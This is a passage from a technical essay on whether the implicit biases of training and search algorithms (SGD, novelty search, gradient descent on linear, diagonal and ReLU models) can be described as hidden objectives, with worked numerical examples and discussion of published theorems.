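Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training neural networks, may behave in part like the loop. At each step, it estimates from a small random batch of examples how to reduce the loss, which is the network's error on its training data, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Different batches give different estimates, so the steps are noisy. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, approximate this process in continuous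 time and assume that it has a unique long-run distribution over parameter settings, ρˢˢ. From this they define a potential

Φ(*x*) = −(η/2*b*) ln ρˢˢ(*x*)

where *x* is a setting of the parameters, η is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and *b* is the number of examples in a batch. Settings that training visits often have a low potential. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that training steadily lowers the average of Φ minus η/2*b* times the entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution is spread. Up to a constant, this quantity is the KL divergence from the long-run distribution multiplied by η/2*b*. To that extent the result is the general theorem again, with an objective defined by where the search ends up.

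Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the potential Φ coincides with the loss that the programmer wrote only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting. They differ, for example, when the loss for two parameters is (*x*² + *y*²)/2 and the variance of the noise is 100 times larger along *x* than along *y*. Training then spreads ten times as widely along *x*, and Φ is *x*²/2 + 50*y*². An error of 1 in either parameter adds 0.5 to the loss, but an error of 1 in *y* adds 50 to Φ. Someone who inferred the objective from how widely each parameter varies during training would conclude that *y* matters far more than *x*, when *y* only receives less noise.

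Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image-recognition networks and found it extremely uneven, confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They argue that this makes SGD circulate through closed loops, which leaves the falling quantity unchanged. Uneven noise is not quite enough, since the two-parameter example has it but satisfies detailed balance and doesn't circulate. Near a minimum, circulation also requires the noise to be out of line with the directions in which the loss curves most and least.

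For evidence, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. If the parameters were only jittering around a minimum, their movements should soon have become uncorrelated. Instead, they stayed correlated over long stretches and had slow periodic components. The gradient, which is zero at a minimum, shrank only about threefold. These results are consistent with the parameters moving in loops, but they don't prove that the loops are the ones the theory describes. The theory also assumes that the force driving the loops doesn't make probability build up or drain away anywhere. Chaudhari and Soatto add that engineers train real networks for only a few passes, in discrete steps, so the long-run distribution may be a poor guide to where training stops.

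In Chaudhari and Soatto's account, the potential Φ depends on the network's architecture and the data but not on the learning rate or batch size, which only change the weight on the entropy. This makes Φ closer to a stable objective than the π of an arbitrary search, because one function covers a whole family of training runs. Φ must still be recalculated for each new dataset, and it doesn't determine by itself how the search moves. In their example, the potential has two low points and stays fixed while they vary the strength of an added rotating force. When the force is strong enough, the search circles the saddle between the two points.

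### Novelty search as even coverage

If novelty search also has a long-run distribution, that distribution is the obvious candidate for its hidden objective. In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) propose a model in which this distribution is uniform, so the search eventually behaves as if it were picking behaviours at random with equal probability. They checked the model against one classic novelty search experiment.

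On this account, the long-run tendency favours no behaviour over any other, as Lehman and Stanley said of the novelty score. The objective is also easy to write down. If behaviour space is divided into *N* cells, the divergence of the visits from a uniform distribution equals ln *N* minus their entropy, so getting closer to uniform is the same as raising the entropy.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) starts from that objective and builds a search for it. The agent moves between states in an environment that offers no reward, and tries to maximise the entropy of its visits. The method keeps a mixture of policies, which are rules for acting. Each round, it estimates how often the mixture visits each state, gives every state a temporary reward, finds a policy that does well on those rewards, and adds this policy to the mixture with a small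 weight. The temporary reward is the rate at which extra visits to the state would raise the entropy. Apart from a constant, this equals −ln *d*(*s*), where *d*(*s*) is the state's share of visits.

With three states that receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the visits, the rewards are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. If the first and third states swapped shares, they would swap rewards too. The ranking of states changes as the search proceeds, much as the novelty score changes when robots crowd into one area, but the entropy function stays the same. Hazan and colleagues prove that the method can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value if the estimates and planning are good enough and the entropy is slightly smoothed.

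This search has a stable objective, but the objective ranks distributions of visits across states, and no fixed reward for each state could replace it. Suppose an agent can divide its time between two rooms as it likes. With fixed rewards, its average reward is a linear function of the time it spends in the first room, so it does best by staying in the better room. If the rewards are equal, every division is equally good. Maximising entropy instead requires an even split. The same method can also target any other distribution the programmer specifies, so someone who wanted more visits to one room could state that goal openly.

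Novelty search resembles this method because a candidate far from its nearest neighbours is usually in an area the search has rarely visited. The resemblance depends on the distance measure and the archive, as Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) found in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* using a spiral-shaped behaviour space. They biased the search in two ways. It measured straight-line distance across the coils, which made the inner coils look crowded, and its mutations tended to move candidates outwards. Without an archive, the search got stuck near the outer edge. It covered the whole spiral only after they removed both biases by measuring distance along the curve and making the mutations even.

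An unlimited archive had the same effect without removing either bias. The population first moved outwards. Once the archive had filled up there, the centre became relatively novel and the population moved back, and these swings gradually died away. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed, and the search needed more than 1,000 to succeed reliably. Salehi and colleagues worked with a single curve, which has only one route between any two places, and they note that the problem may be less severe in spaces with more dimensions. Still, the experiment shows that the novelty formula alone does not guarantee even coverage. The "objective" one would infer from the long-run distribution can change with the size of the archive.

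A search that covers behaviours evenly can also favour some networks over others. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found that in three simulated tasks the search promoted networks whose mutated offspring scatter widely over behaviour space, and kept doing so long after it had reached the limits of that space. The novelty score does not measure this scatter, but networks with widely scattered offspring have more chances to place one in a rarely visited part of the space.

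### What the archive changes

An archive also affects whether the KL theorem applies. The theorem requires that the next step depend only on the present state, and Cover warns that merging several states into one can destroy this property. Describing novelty search by its current population alone merges states that differ only in their archives, yet the same population will move differently depending on what the archive contains.

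For example, suppose a search always produces whichever of A and B its archive holds fewer of, and tosses a coin if they are tied. The archive starts with a single A left over from an earlier run, and every candidate is added to it. The first candidate is instead decided by a coin toss. The probability of B is 1/2 for the first candidate, 3/4 for the second and third, and 1/2 for the fourth. The divergence from an even split therefore rises from 0 to 0.131, stays there for one step, and returns to 0. Under fixed rules with an even long-run split, the divergence would have stayed at 0.

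Counting the archive as part of the state restores fixed rules. But an archive that only grows never returns to an earlier condition, so the population and archive together have no long-run distribution, and the theorem yields no target. If the archive has a maximum size and discards old entries at random, a long-run distribution may exist, but it is over combinations of populations and archives.

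Memory can also improve exploration, depending on the objective. Hazan and colleagues point out that an agent without memory can match any average visit distribution that an agent with memory can achieve. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) shows that memory can still help when the aim is even coverage within a single run. An agent that chooses between two rooms by tossing a coin averages five visits to each in ten steps, but it visits each room exactly five times in only about 25% of runs. An agent that remembers where it has been can alternate between the rooms and split its visits evenly every time. However, Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

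In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) make a related objection to the uniform-sampling account, arguing that a search with an archive "should really do better" than uniform sampling. A hundred independent random draws from a hundred equally likely cells leave about 37 empty, whereas a search that could always go to an empty cell would leave none. Bowman and Grindrod suggest that novelty search has two "meta-objectives", reaching far across the space and leaving no large holes in it.

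*Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) states the archive's supposed objective more precisely. An archive is an ε-cover of a space if every point of the space lies within ε of some archived point, and an ε-packing if any two archived points are more than 2ε apart. Wiegand argues that novelty search is really searching for an archive that covers the space and packs its points efficiently, and that it seems to have no objective only because observers rank individual candidates. In tests of a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, coverage stopped improving within 500 generations for every population size tried, so the search did not diverge, although its advocates had said it would.

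The argument about archives is more convincing than the test of packing. Wiegand's definition depends on the closest pair of points, but the experiments estimated packing as half the distance between the furthest pair, which measures how far the archive has spread. The novelty threshold doesn't ensure good packing either, because it uses an average over several neighbours, as Bowman and Grindrod observe. With Wiegand's threshold of 0.45 and three neighbours, a candidate with neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 has an average distance of 0.5, so it enters the archive even though it almost duplicates a point already there. The archive rule therefore promotes something close to efficient coverage but doesn't quite optimise it.

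### Separating the goal from the planner

Each of these searches had at least two descriptions that fit its movements. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a planner is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and the observer sees only the policy. They prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner leads from one to the other, so the difficulty is general. Knowing what the agent would do in every possible situation would not remove the difficulty, because a policy in their sense already includes that.

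Their proof that a preference for simplicity does not help has two steps. First, applying the planner to the reward produces the agent's policy, so no pair of planner and reward that fits the agent can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Another has a planner that maximises a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, much like a function that scores only the solution actually reached as best. A third reverses the sign of that reward and has a planner that minimises it. All of these pairs come within a constant of the simplest possible description, whereas the true pair may be much more complex if the agent is irrational in complicated ways.

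Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't infer an objective from behaviour without further assumptions. For a search program, some of these can come from the source code, but the code is less informative when the disputed objective is supposed to emerge from many parts working together, as with the potential in SGD.

Interventions offer another answer. Kenton and colleagues test for agents by representing each part of a system with two variables, one for its value and one for the rule that sets the value. An investigator changes one rule at a time and checks which others adapt. If the rule for a system's actions adapts when the rule behind some outcome changes, the outcome matters to the system. If it still adapts after the investigator has cut off all the outcome's further effects, the system seeks the outcome for its own sake.

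In the three-outcome loop, an investigator could rewire the clockwise command at A so that it no longer moves the search. The program would still issue that command 60% of the time and would get stuck at A more often. A program that aimed to keep circulating would switch to another route if it had one. The loop therefore fails the pursuit test for circulation, even though "it wants to go clockwise" describes its ordinary movements quite well.

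MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Given a causal model of a system and its surroundings, they measure how much better one can predict the system's choices by treating it as a noisy maximiser of some utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. A system that always takes the better of two actions scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that tosses a coin scores zero. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome its actions can't affect.

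For a single step of the loop, with the three starting positions equally likely, the goal of moving clockwise scores 0.148. No ranking of A, B and C scores above zero, because the next position is equally likely to be any of the three, as it would be if the search chose at random. By this measure, the loop has no preferred outcome but does have a modest preference for a direction. An investigator will therefore find a preference only if the list of possible goals includes directions of movement.

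Neither definition overturns Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because one could still treat the complete table of a system's responses to interventions as one large behaviour and write a planner that produces the table whatever the reward. The pursuit claim does not require ruling out that planner. It is only the claim that the responses follow a certain pattern, which can be checked in the table.

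The table may be hard to get, however. The investigator has to choose the variables, as the loop illustrates, and MacDermott and colleagues' method also requires a causal model and a set of candidate goals. Kenton and colleagues' method requires changing how the environment works and then letting the system adapt. In a maze experiment, the investigator can do this by editing a few lines of code and running the search again. But an investigator testing whether the training of a large neural network pursues a goal would have to repeat the training after every change.

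## Cases where a bias equals an objective

For some simple models, mathematicians have proved that training minimises a particular function, although no programmer wrote it into the program. These theorems are the best evidence that a bias can be a hidden objective. Most of them concern models with more parameters than training examples, in which many parameter settings fit the data perfectly and so have the same loss.

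### The solution nearest the start

Suppose a model has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and its only training example requires *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. Every point on the line defined by this equation fits the example perfectly. If *e* is the error, *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5, and the loss is *e*²/2, then the gradient is *e* × (1, 2). The gradient always lies along the example's input vector, (1, 2), so gradient descent can move only along the line through its starting point in that direction. From (0, 0) it can reach points of the form (*c*, 2*c*), and the one with no error is (1, 2). From (3, 0) it can reach (3 + *c*, 2*c*), and it ends at (3.4, 0.8).

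Both paths meet the line of solutions at a right angle, so each ends at the solution nearest its start. The argument also works with more examples. Every step is a combination of the examples' input vectors, and any two perfect fits differ by a vector at right angles to all of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, training therefore reaches the one perfect fit that minimises ‖*w* − *w*₀‖², the squared distance from the starting point *w*₀. If training starts at the origin, this is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is how *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states the result.

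The conditions are mild: the model must be linear, the loss must be squared error, and the steps must be small enough for training to converge. Anyone who knows the starting point *w*₀ can write the function down before seeing any data and use it to predict the outcome for every dataset. This meets the requirement of the stable-objective claim, although the function includes the starting point.

The pursuit claim fails, however. Suppose training starts at the origin on an example that requires *w*₁ = 3, which moves the weights to (3, 0). The programmer then replaces that example with the one that requires *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. A system that was trying to keep its weights small would go to (1, 2), which has a squared length of 5. Gradient descent goes to (3.4, 0.8), which has a squared length of 12.2, because it cannot undo earlier movement at right angles to (1, 2). If the loss had included even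 a slight penalty on length, training would have ended close to (1, 2).

The function that training minimises also depends on how the program stores the weights. Suppose it stores the first weight as *u*₁ = *w*₁/3 and trains *u*₁ and *w*₂. The model can still represent the same predictions, but the input vector is now (3, 2), and training from zero ends at *w* = (3.46, 0.77) instead of (1, 2). Training has now minimised *w*₁²/9 + *w*₂².

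### The widest margin

In classification, the starting weights can lose their influence altogether. A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. Each training example's score is this sum, with its sign flipped for one class so that a positive score always means a correct answer. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero, so if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, training makes the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted classes, so what matters is which direction they approach.

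Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns the classifier's weights toward the direction with the maximum margin, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest example. The support vector machine, an older method, finds the same boundary by solving for it explicitly. Gradient descent finds it because examples with high scores have almost no effect on the gradient. If two examples score 10 and 12, the lower-scoring one counts about e² = 7.4 times as much in the gradient. Once the classifier's weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights line up with a combination of their input vectors. Weights that are such a combination of the nearest examples satisfy the mathematical condition for a maximum margin.

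*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result to the minimum-norm solution in regression, since each picks out one perfect classifier or fit among infinitely many. But the margin result is better evidence for a hidden objective, because it holds from any starting point. Disturbing the weights halfway through training just creates a new starting point, from which training approaches the same direction as before. This satisfies only a limited version of the pursuit claim, because training corrects for a change in the weights but not for a change in how the weights respond to training. Storing *w*₁ as three times another parameter, for example, would again change which boundary training finds.

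The theorem applies only to gradient descent, and it requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin based on a different measure of length, and Soudry and colleagues note that the optimiser Adam also changes the inductive bias. The treatment of the constant term *b* matters too. If a programmer adds it in the usual way, as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, training minimises ‖*w*‖² + *b*² subject to the margin, whereas the standard support vector machine minimises ‖*w*‖² alone.

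Training also approaches this objective very slowly. After *t* steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/log *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold and the gap by about half. A run of ordinary length may therefore stop well short of the best margin, although the margin can keep improving long after the classifier makes no mistakes on its training data.

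*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) mentions that training has the same bias in fully connected deep linear networks, which multiply their inputs by several matrices in turn. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The guarantee is weaker for those networks because the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin possible.

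### A penalty that depends on the starting scale

The starting point can also change the kind of penalty that training minimises. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a "diagonal" linear network that represents each weight as a difference of two squares, *wᵢ* = *aᵢ*² − *bᵢ*². All the *a*'s and *b*'s start at the same value, α, so every *wᵢ* starts at zero. The network can represent the same predictions as ordinary linear regression, but training adjusts the *a*'s and *b*'s instead of the *wᵢ* directly.

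Under gradient flow, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* change at rates proportional to their own sizes, so one grows exponentially while the other shrinks. This gives *wᵢ* = 2α² sinh(*sᵢ*), where *sᵢ* is proportional to a running total of the gradients for that weight. The *s*'s, taken together, are a combination of the examples' input vectors. In ordinary regression from the origin that was true of the weights themselves, whereas here it is true of arcsinh(*wᵢ*/2α²). Working backwards from this, Woodworth and colleagues found the function that the network minimises among perfect fits:

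Q(*w*) = α² Σ *q*(*wᵢ*/α²), where *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* arcsinh(*z*/2)

When α is large, Q is almost proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training finds the solution with the smallest L2 (Euclidean) norm. When α is tiny, Q behaves like the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions in which many weights are zero. For the example *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, the smallest L2 norm is at (1, 2) and the smallest L1 norm is at (0, 2.5). Solving for the endpoint at four values of α gives:

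| Starting value α | Final *w*₁ | Final *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

The scale of the initialization affects how many examples are needed to predict well. Woodworth and colleagues show that if only a few of the true weights are nonzero, a small initialization can recover them from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, while a large one needs roughly as many examples as there are weights. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) reports that the solution also moves towards the one with the smallest L2 norm if the parameters that multiply together to make a weight begin at very different sizes.

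Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for the L1 limit required an exponentially small α. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, show that convergence is often much faster than this guarantee implies. They measure the initial scale by α², the starting size of each square. In a two-layer network, the distance from the minimum-L1 solution shrinks in proportion to this scale raised to the power 1 − ϱ, where ϱ is a number from 0 up to 1 that depends on the data. In the example above, ϱ is 1/2, which is why making α ten times smaller makes *w*₁ about ten times smaller. In their tests with noisy data, ϱ was very close to 1, so the distance shrank slowly. Networks with three or more layers avoid this problem because their distance shrinks in direct proportion to the scale.

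For any given α, Q is the same for every dataset, so this network also satisfies the stable-objective claim. But someone who compared two runs that differed only in α, a number that programmers often choose for numerical convenience, might attribute an objective of small weights to one run and an objective of few nonzero weights to the other.

### When training is equivalent to mirror descent

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a general condition under which such functions exist. They use an older optimisation method called *mirror descent*, which transforms the weights using the gradient of a convex function *R*, applies each gradient step to the transformed copy, and then transforms the result back. If *R* is half the squared length of the weights, the copy is identical to the weights and the method is ordinary gradient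 descent. For the diagonal network, each weight *wᵢ* becomes arcsinh(*wᵢ*/2α²) in the copy. If mirror descent starts where *R* is lowest and reaches a perfect fit in linear regression, that fit has the lowest *R* of all perfect fits.

Li and colleagues' condition is that the parametrisation be *commuting*. Imagine adjusting the underlying parameters in the direction that raises one weight fastest, for a fixed time, and then doing the same for another weight. The parametrisation commutes if the order of the moves doesn't affect where the parameters end up. The diagonal network meets this condition because each weight has its own *a* and *b*. Matrix factorisation, in which weights share parameters, does not. Suppose two of the weights are *a*² and *ab*, and the parameters (*a*, *b*) start at (1, 0). Raising *a*² until *a* has doubled leads to (2, 0), and raising *ab* for a certain time then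 leads to (2.5, 1.5). In the opposite order, the same moves lead to (1.25, 0.75) and then (2.5, 0.75).

If the parametrisation commutes and meets some technical conditions, gradient flow on the parameters is the same as mirror descent on the weights with some function *R*. This function depends only on the parametrisation and the starting point, not on the data or the loss, even if the loss changes during training. This is a very strong form of the stable-objective claim. Conversely, for any *R* of the type that mirror descent uses, some commuting parametrisation makes gradient flow minimise it. In principle, then, a programmer could hide a wide range of convex penalties in the way a program stores its weights, without writing them into the loss.

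Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) write in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* that the commuting condition is "rarely satisfied in practical scenarios". They prove a weaker result for networks of any depth built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Arbitrarily close to any starting point, there are starting points from which training can be described by a smaller set of quantities. These quantities follow their own gradient flow, with distances that depend only on the quantities and the starting point. This gives training a geometry that doesn't depend on the data, but it doesn't guarantee a function that the endpoint minimises, and theorists have ruled out such a function for some ReLU models.

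A hidden function can exist even when the standard equivalence fails. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) analyse a fully connected linear network with two layers. No *R* reproduces its training path at the original speed, but the function (2/3)‖*w*‖^(3/2) reproduces the path if the speed can vary along it. Azulay and colleagues had found this function earlier, assuming that training converges to a perfect fit. Vega and colleagues prove convergence when the two layers start in balance and the initial loss is below the loss at *w* = 0. Training then ends at the perfect fit closest to the start, by a measure of distance derived from this function. If the weights start near zero, this fit is close to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

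Weight decay, a common technique that continually shrinks the parameters, makes *R* change during training. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) shows that the change remains after the programmer switches the decay off. In the diagonal network, decay shrinks every *a* and *b* by the same factor, which has the same effect on the endpoint as a smaller α. If the parameters start at 1 and decay has shrunk them tenfold by the time it stops, training on *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 ends at (0.155, 2.422), just as if they had started at 0.1. The code penalized the squares of the parameters, but the lasting effect was to move the hidden penalty on the weights from L2 towards L1. One can still predict the outcome, but only by knowing the decay schedule as well as the starting parameters.

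### A prior as a penalty

Bayesian statistics offers another way to turn a bias into an objective. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability before it sees the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hypothesis *h* after seeing data *D* is proportional to P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*). The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one that minimises

−ln P(*D* | *h*) − ln P(*h*)

The left-hand term measures how badly the hypothesis fits the data, and −ln P(*h*) penalises hypotheses with low prior probability. In the regression example, suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the data also has variance 1. The learner then minimises half the squared error plus half the squared length of the weights, which gives (0.83, 1.67). As the noise shrinks to zero, the answer approaches (1, 2), the solution that gradient descent reaches from the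 origin. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, produces an L1 penalty instead.

This penalty is the same for every dataset, so the stable-objective claim holds, but only because the learner looks for the most probable hypothesis. With a prior of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the same odds as the proposal rule that picked A 90% of the time, the penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, so A has an advantage of 2.20, or ln 9. This learner will choose B only if the data are more than nine times as likely under B as under A. A learner that instead draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, will choose B 10% of the time when the data fit both equally well. Both learners have the same prior, but only the first treats it as part of an objective. For both, the prior matters less as data accumulate, because A's advantage stays at 2.20.

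With continuous parameters, the penalty also depends on how one writes the parameter. If ln *w* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its probability density peaks at 0, which corresponds to *w* = 1. But the density of *w* peaks at about 0.37.

A penalty that corresponds to a prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the world. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) asked which function a learner should minimise, among weights that fit the data perfectly, to make the best predictions. They found that the best function depends on the distribution of the true weights, and gave conditions under which the ordinary minimum-norm solution is optimal. Gradient descent from the origin finds that solution whether or not the conditions hold.

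### Step size and noise as extra terms in the loss

Most of the results on mirror descent assume infinitely small steps. Real steps are finite, and each follows the slope at its starting point even though the slope changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that one can account for most of the resulting error by changing the loss. With a step size *h*, gradient descent on a loss *E* closely follows gradient flow on

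*E* + (*h*/4) ‖∇*E*‖²

The extra term penalises points where the loss is steep. For *E* = *w*²/2 and a single step of size 0.1 from *w* = 1, gradient descent moves to 0.9. Gradient flow on *E* for the same time reaches 0.9048, an error of 0.0048, while gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.9003, an error of 0.0003.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predicts with their product. Suppose the data require *ab* = 1 and training starts at (3, 0). With infinitely small steps, training ends at (3.018, 0.331), with steps of 0.1 at (3.003, 0.333), and with steps of 0.15 at (2.980, 0.336). Larger steps lead to solutions with slightly smaller parameters overall, where the loss is flatter.

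However, this extra term is an unusual objective because it ranks no perfect fit above another. The gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so the modified loss is zero there too. The term affects the outcome only by changing the path that training takes, so predicting where training will end requires following that path from its start. This is not necessary with the squared distance in linear regression or with Q in the diagonal network. Although the term's formula is the same for every dataset, it is therefore weaker evidence for the stable-objective claim than those two functions are.

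Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a version of the extra term for stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small batches. This version uses the average squared gradient of the batches instead of the squared gradient of the whole dataset. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3, the overall gradient is zero but the average square is 9, so the modified loss also penalises points where the batches' gradients differ. The result describes the average over all possible batch orders, and individual runs can differ from it. It also requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass to be small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation".

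*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives the corresponding extra term for Adam and a related optimiser, RMSProp. Depending on the optimiser's settings and the stage of training, this term either penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components or, more typically, hinders its reduction. Changing an optimiser setting can therefore reverse the direction of the bias without changing the loss function.

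Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, build a more ambitious theory on the same kind of term. They look for a loss on which many tiny steps would have the same effect as one real step on the original loss. To leading order, their *entropic loss* is

average loss + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4) × expected squared minibatch gradient

where θ stands for the parameters, γ is the strength of weight decay and η is the learning rate. They call the last term an effective entropy. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, use "entropy" for a different quantity, the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings that produce the same function. Their analysis doesn't yet cover stochastic gradient descent.

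The entropic loss can differ between settings that have the same original loss. In the two-parameter model, doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves every prediction unchanged. But the gradient with respect to *a* is proportional to *b*, and the gradient with respect to *b* is proportional to *a*, so the expected squared gradient is proportional to *a*² + *b*². If noise in the data prevents a perfect fit and the best value of *ab* is about 1, this sum is 9.2 at (3.018, 0.331) and only 2 at (1, 1). Training noise should therefore make the parameters drift towards equal size. This reasoning does not favour (1, 1) over (−1, −1), because both have the same loss and squared gradient. Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that, without weight decay, the layers of a ReLU network have equal expected squared gradients at any local minimum of the entropic loss.

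If this account is right, training can satisfy a limited version of the pursuit claim, because the parameters would drift back if someone pushed them along the curve *ab* = 1. As with the other modified losses, the formula is the same for every dataset, but its entropy term depends on the data, the batch size and the learning rate. The derivation leaves out higher-order effects of the learning rate, so the formula is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

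Ziyin and colleagues argue that noise and finite steps make the solution less dependent on the starting point, and that results based on quantities that stay constant during training are "questionable" outside the limit of infinitely small steps. This casts doubt on hidden functions that depend on the starting point, such as those for linear networks. But Matt and Stöger cite work that extends the results for diagonal networks to ordinary gradient descent, and to large steps combined with noisy gradients. In that work, the main effect is that training behaves as if its starting values were smaller. The influence of the starting point also depends on whether the model can fit every example exactly. If it can, every batch has a zero gradient at every solution, so the entropy term vanishes there and the endpoint can still depend on where training began. If the examples conflict, the noise never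 stops, and given enough time it can erase the effect of the starting point.

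## Proofs that some biases minimise no fixed function

In linear regression, every training example acts on the weights until the model fits it, and gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest its start. But an example that gives a ReLU neuron a negative input has no effect on that neuron's weights. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved that this rules out a hidden objective even for a single neuron. If every perfect fit that gradient flow reaches from zero minimises a fixed function *R* of the weights among all perfect fits to the same data, then *R* must have the same value at every nonzero setting of the weights, so it can't rank one nonzero solution above another.

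### One neuron with many endpoints

The neuron in their main example multiplies three inputs by the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It has three training examples:

- inputs (3, −1, 0), target 16
- inputs (4, 2, 0), target 18
- inputs (0, γ, γ), target 0

The first two examples require *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = −1. The third requires γ(*w*₂ + *w*₃) to be zero or negative. For any positive γ, the perfect solutions are therefore the points (5, −1, *s*) with *s* ≤ 1, so changing γ from 1 to 5 leaves them unchanged. The one with the smallest L2 norm is (5, −1, 0).

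All three outputs start at zero. The first two examples initially push the weights in the direction (120, 20, 0), so *w*₂ rises, although it has to end at −1. This lifts the third output above its target, and the third example then pushes *w*₂ and *w*₃ down. Later *w*₂ falls far enough to make *w*₂ + *w*₃ negative. The third output is then zero, as required, and its example stops affecting the weights. The other two examples have 0 as their third input and can't change *w*₃, so it stays fixed from then on. With a larger γ, the third example pushes harder while it is active, and *w*₃ ends lower.

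| γ | Perfect solutions (5, −1, *s*) | Value of *s* where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any *s* | 0 |
| 1 | *s* ≤ 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | *s* ≤ 1 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | *s* ≤ 1 | about −0.21 |

Suppose that training always minimised a fixed function *R* over the available solutions. For γ = 1, 2 and 5, the same solutions are available but training ends at three different ones, so all three must minimise *R* over that set. The endpoint for γ = 0 must have the same value of *R*, because it is also available when γ = 1, 2 or 5, and the other three endpoints are available when γ = 0.

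This shows only that *R* has the same value at a few points on one line. To extend the result, Vardi and Shamir use two symmetries of training. Rotating the input vectors rotates the whole path, and doubling the targets doubles the endpoint. The equality between (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.21) therefore holds between any nonzero vector and a neighbour reached by adding a step at right angles to it, with about 4% of its length. Two vectors of equal length that are close together share such a neighbour, so *R* is constant on every sphere around zero. Each step also lengthens the vector slightly, and roughly 800 steps double its length. *R* is also constant at the lengths between steps, because it never falls as length increases and has the same value after each step.

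Zero is an exception because training starts there and stays there if every target is zero. Vardi and Shamir treat the slope of the ReLU at zero as positive so that training can leave zero in other cases.

In the linear models, the hidden function often depended on the starting point. Allowing for that dependence does not yield a hidden function here, because every run starts from zero. Training also does not minimise the size of the weights. Once the third example is inactive, raising *w*₃ back to zero would shorten the weight vector without worsening the fit, but *w*₃ does not move.

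The example depends on the flat part of the ReLU. If the neuron's output always rises with its input, each target corresponds to exactly one value of the weighted sum. The problem is then a set of linear equations, and Vardi and Shamir show that if training reaches a perfect fit, it is the one nearest the starting point, as in linear regression.

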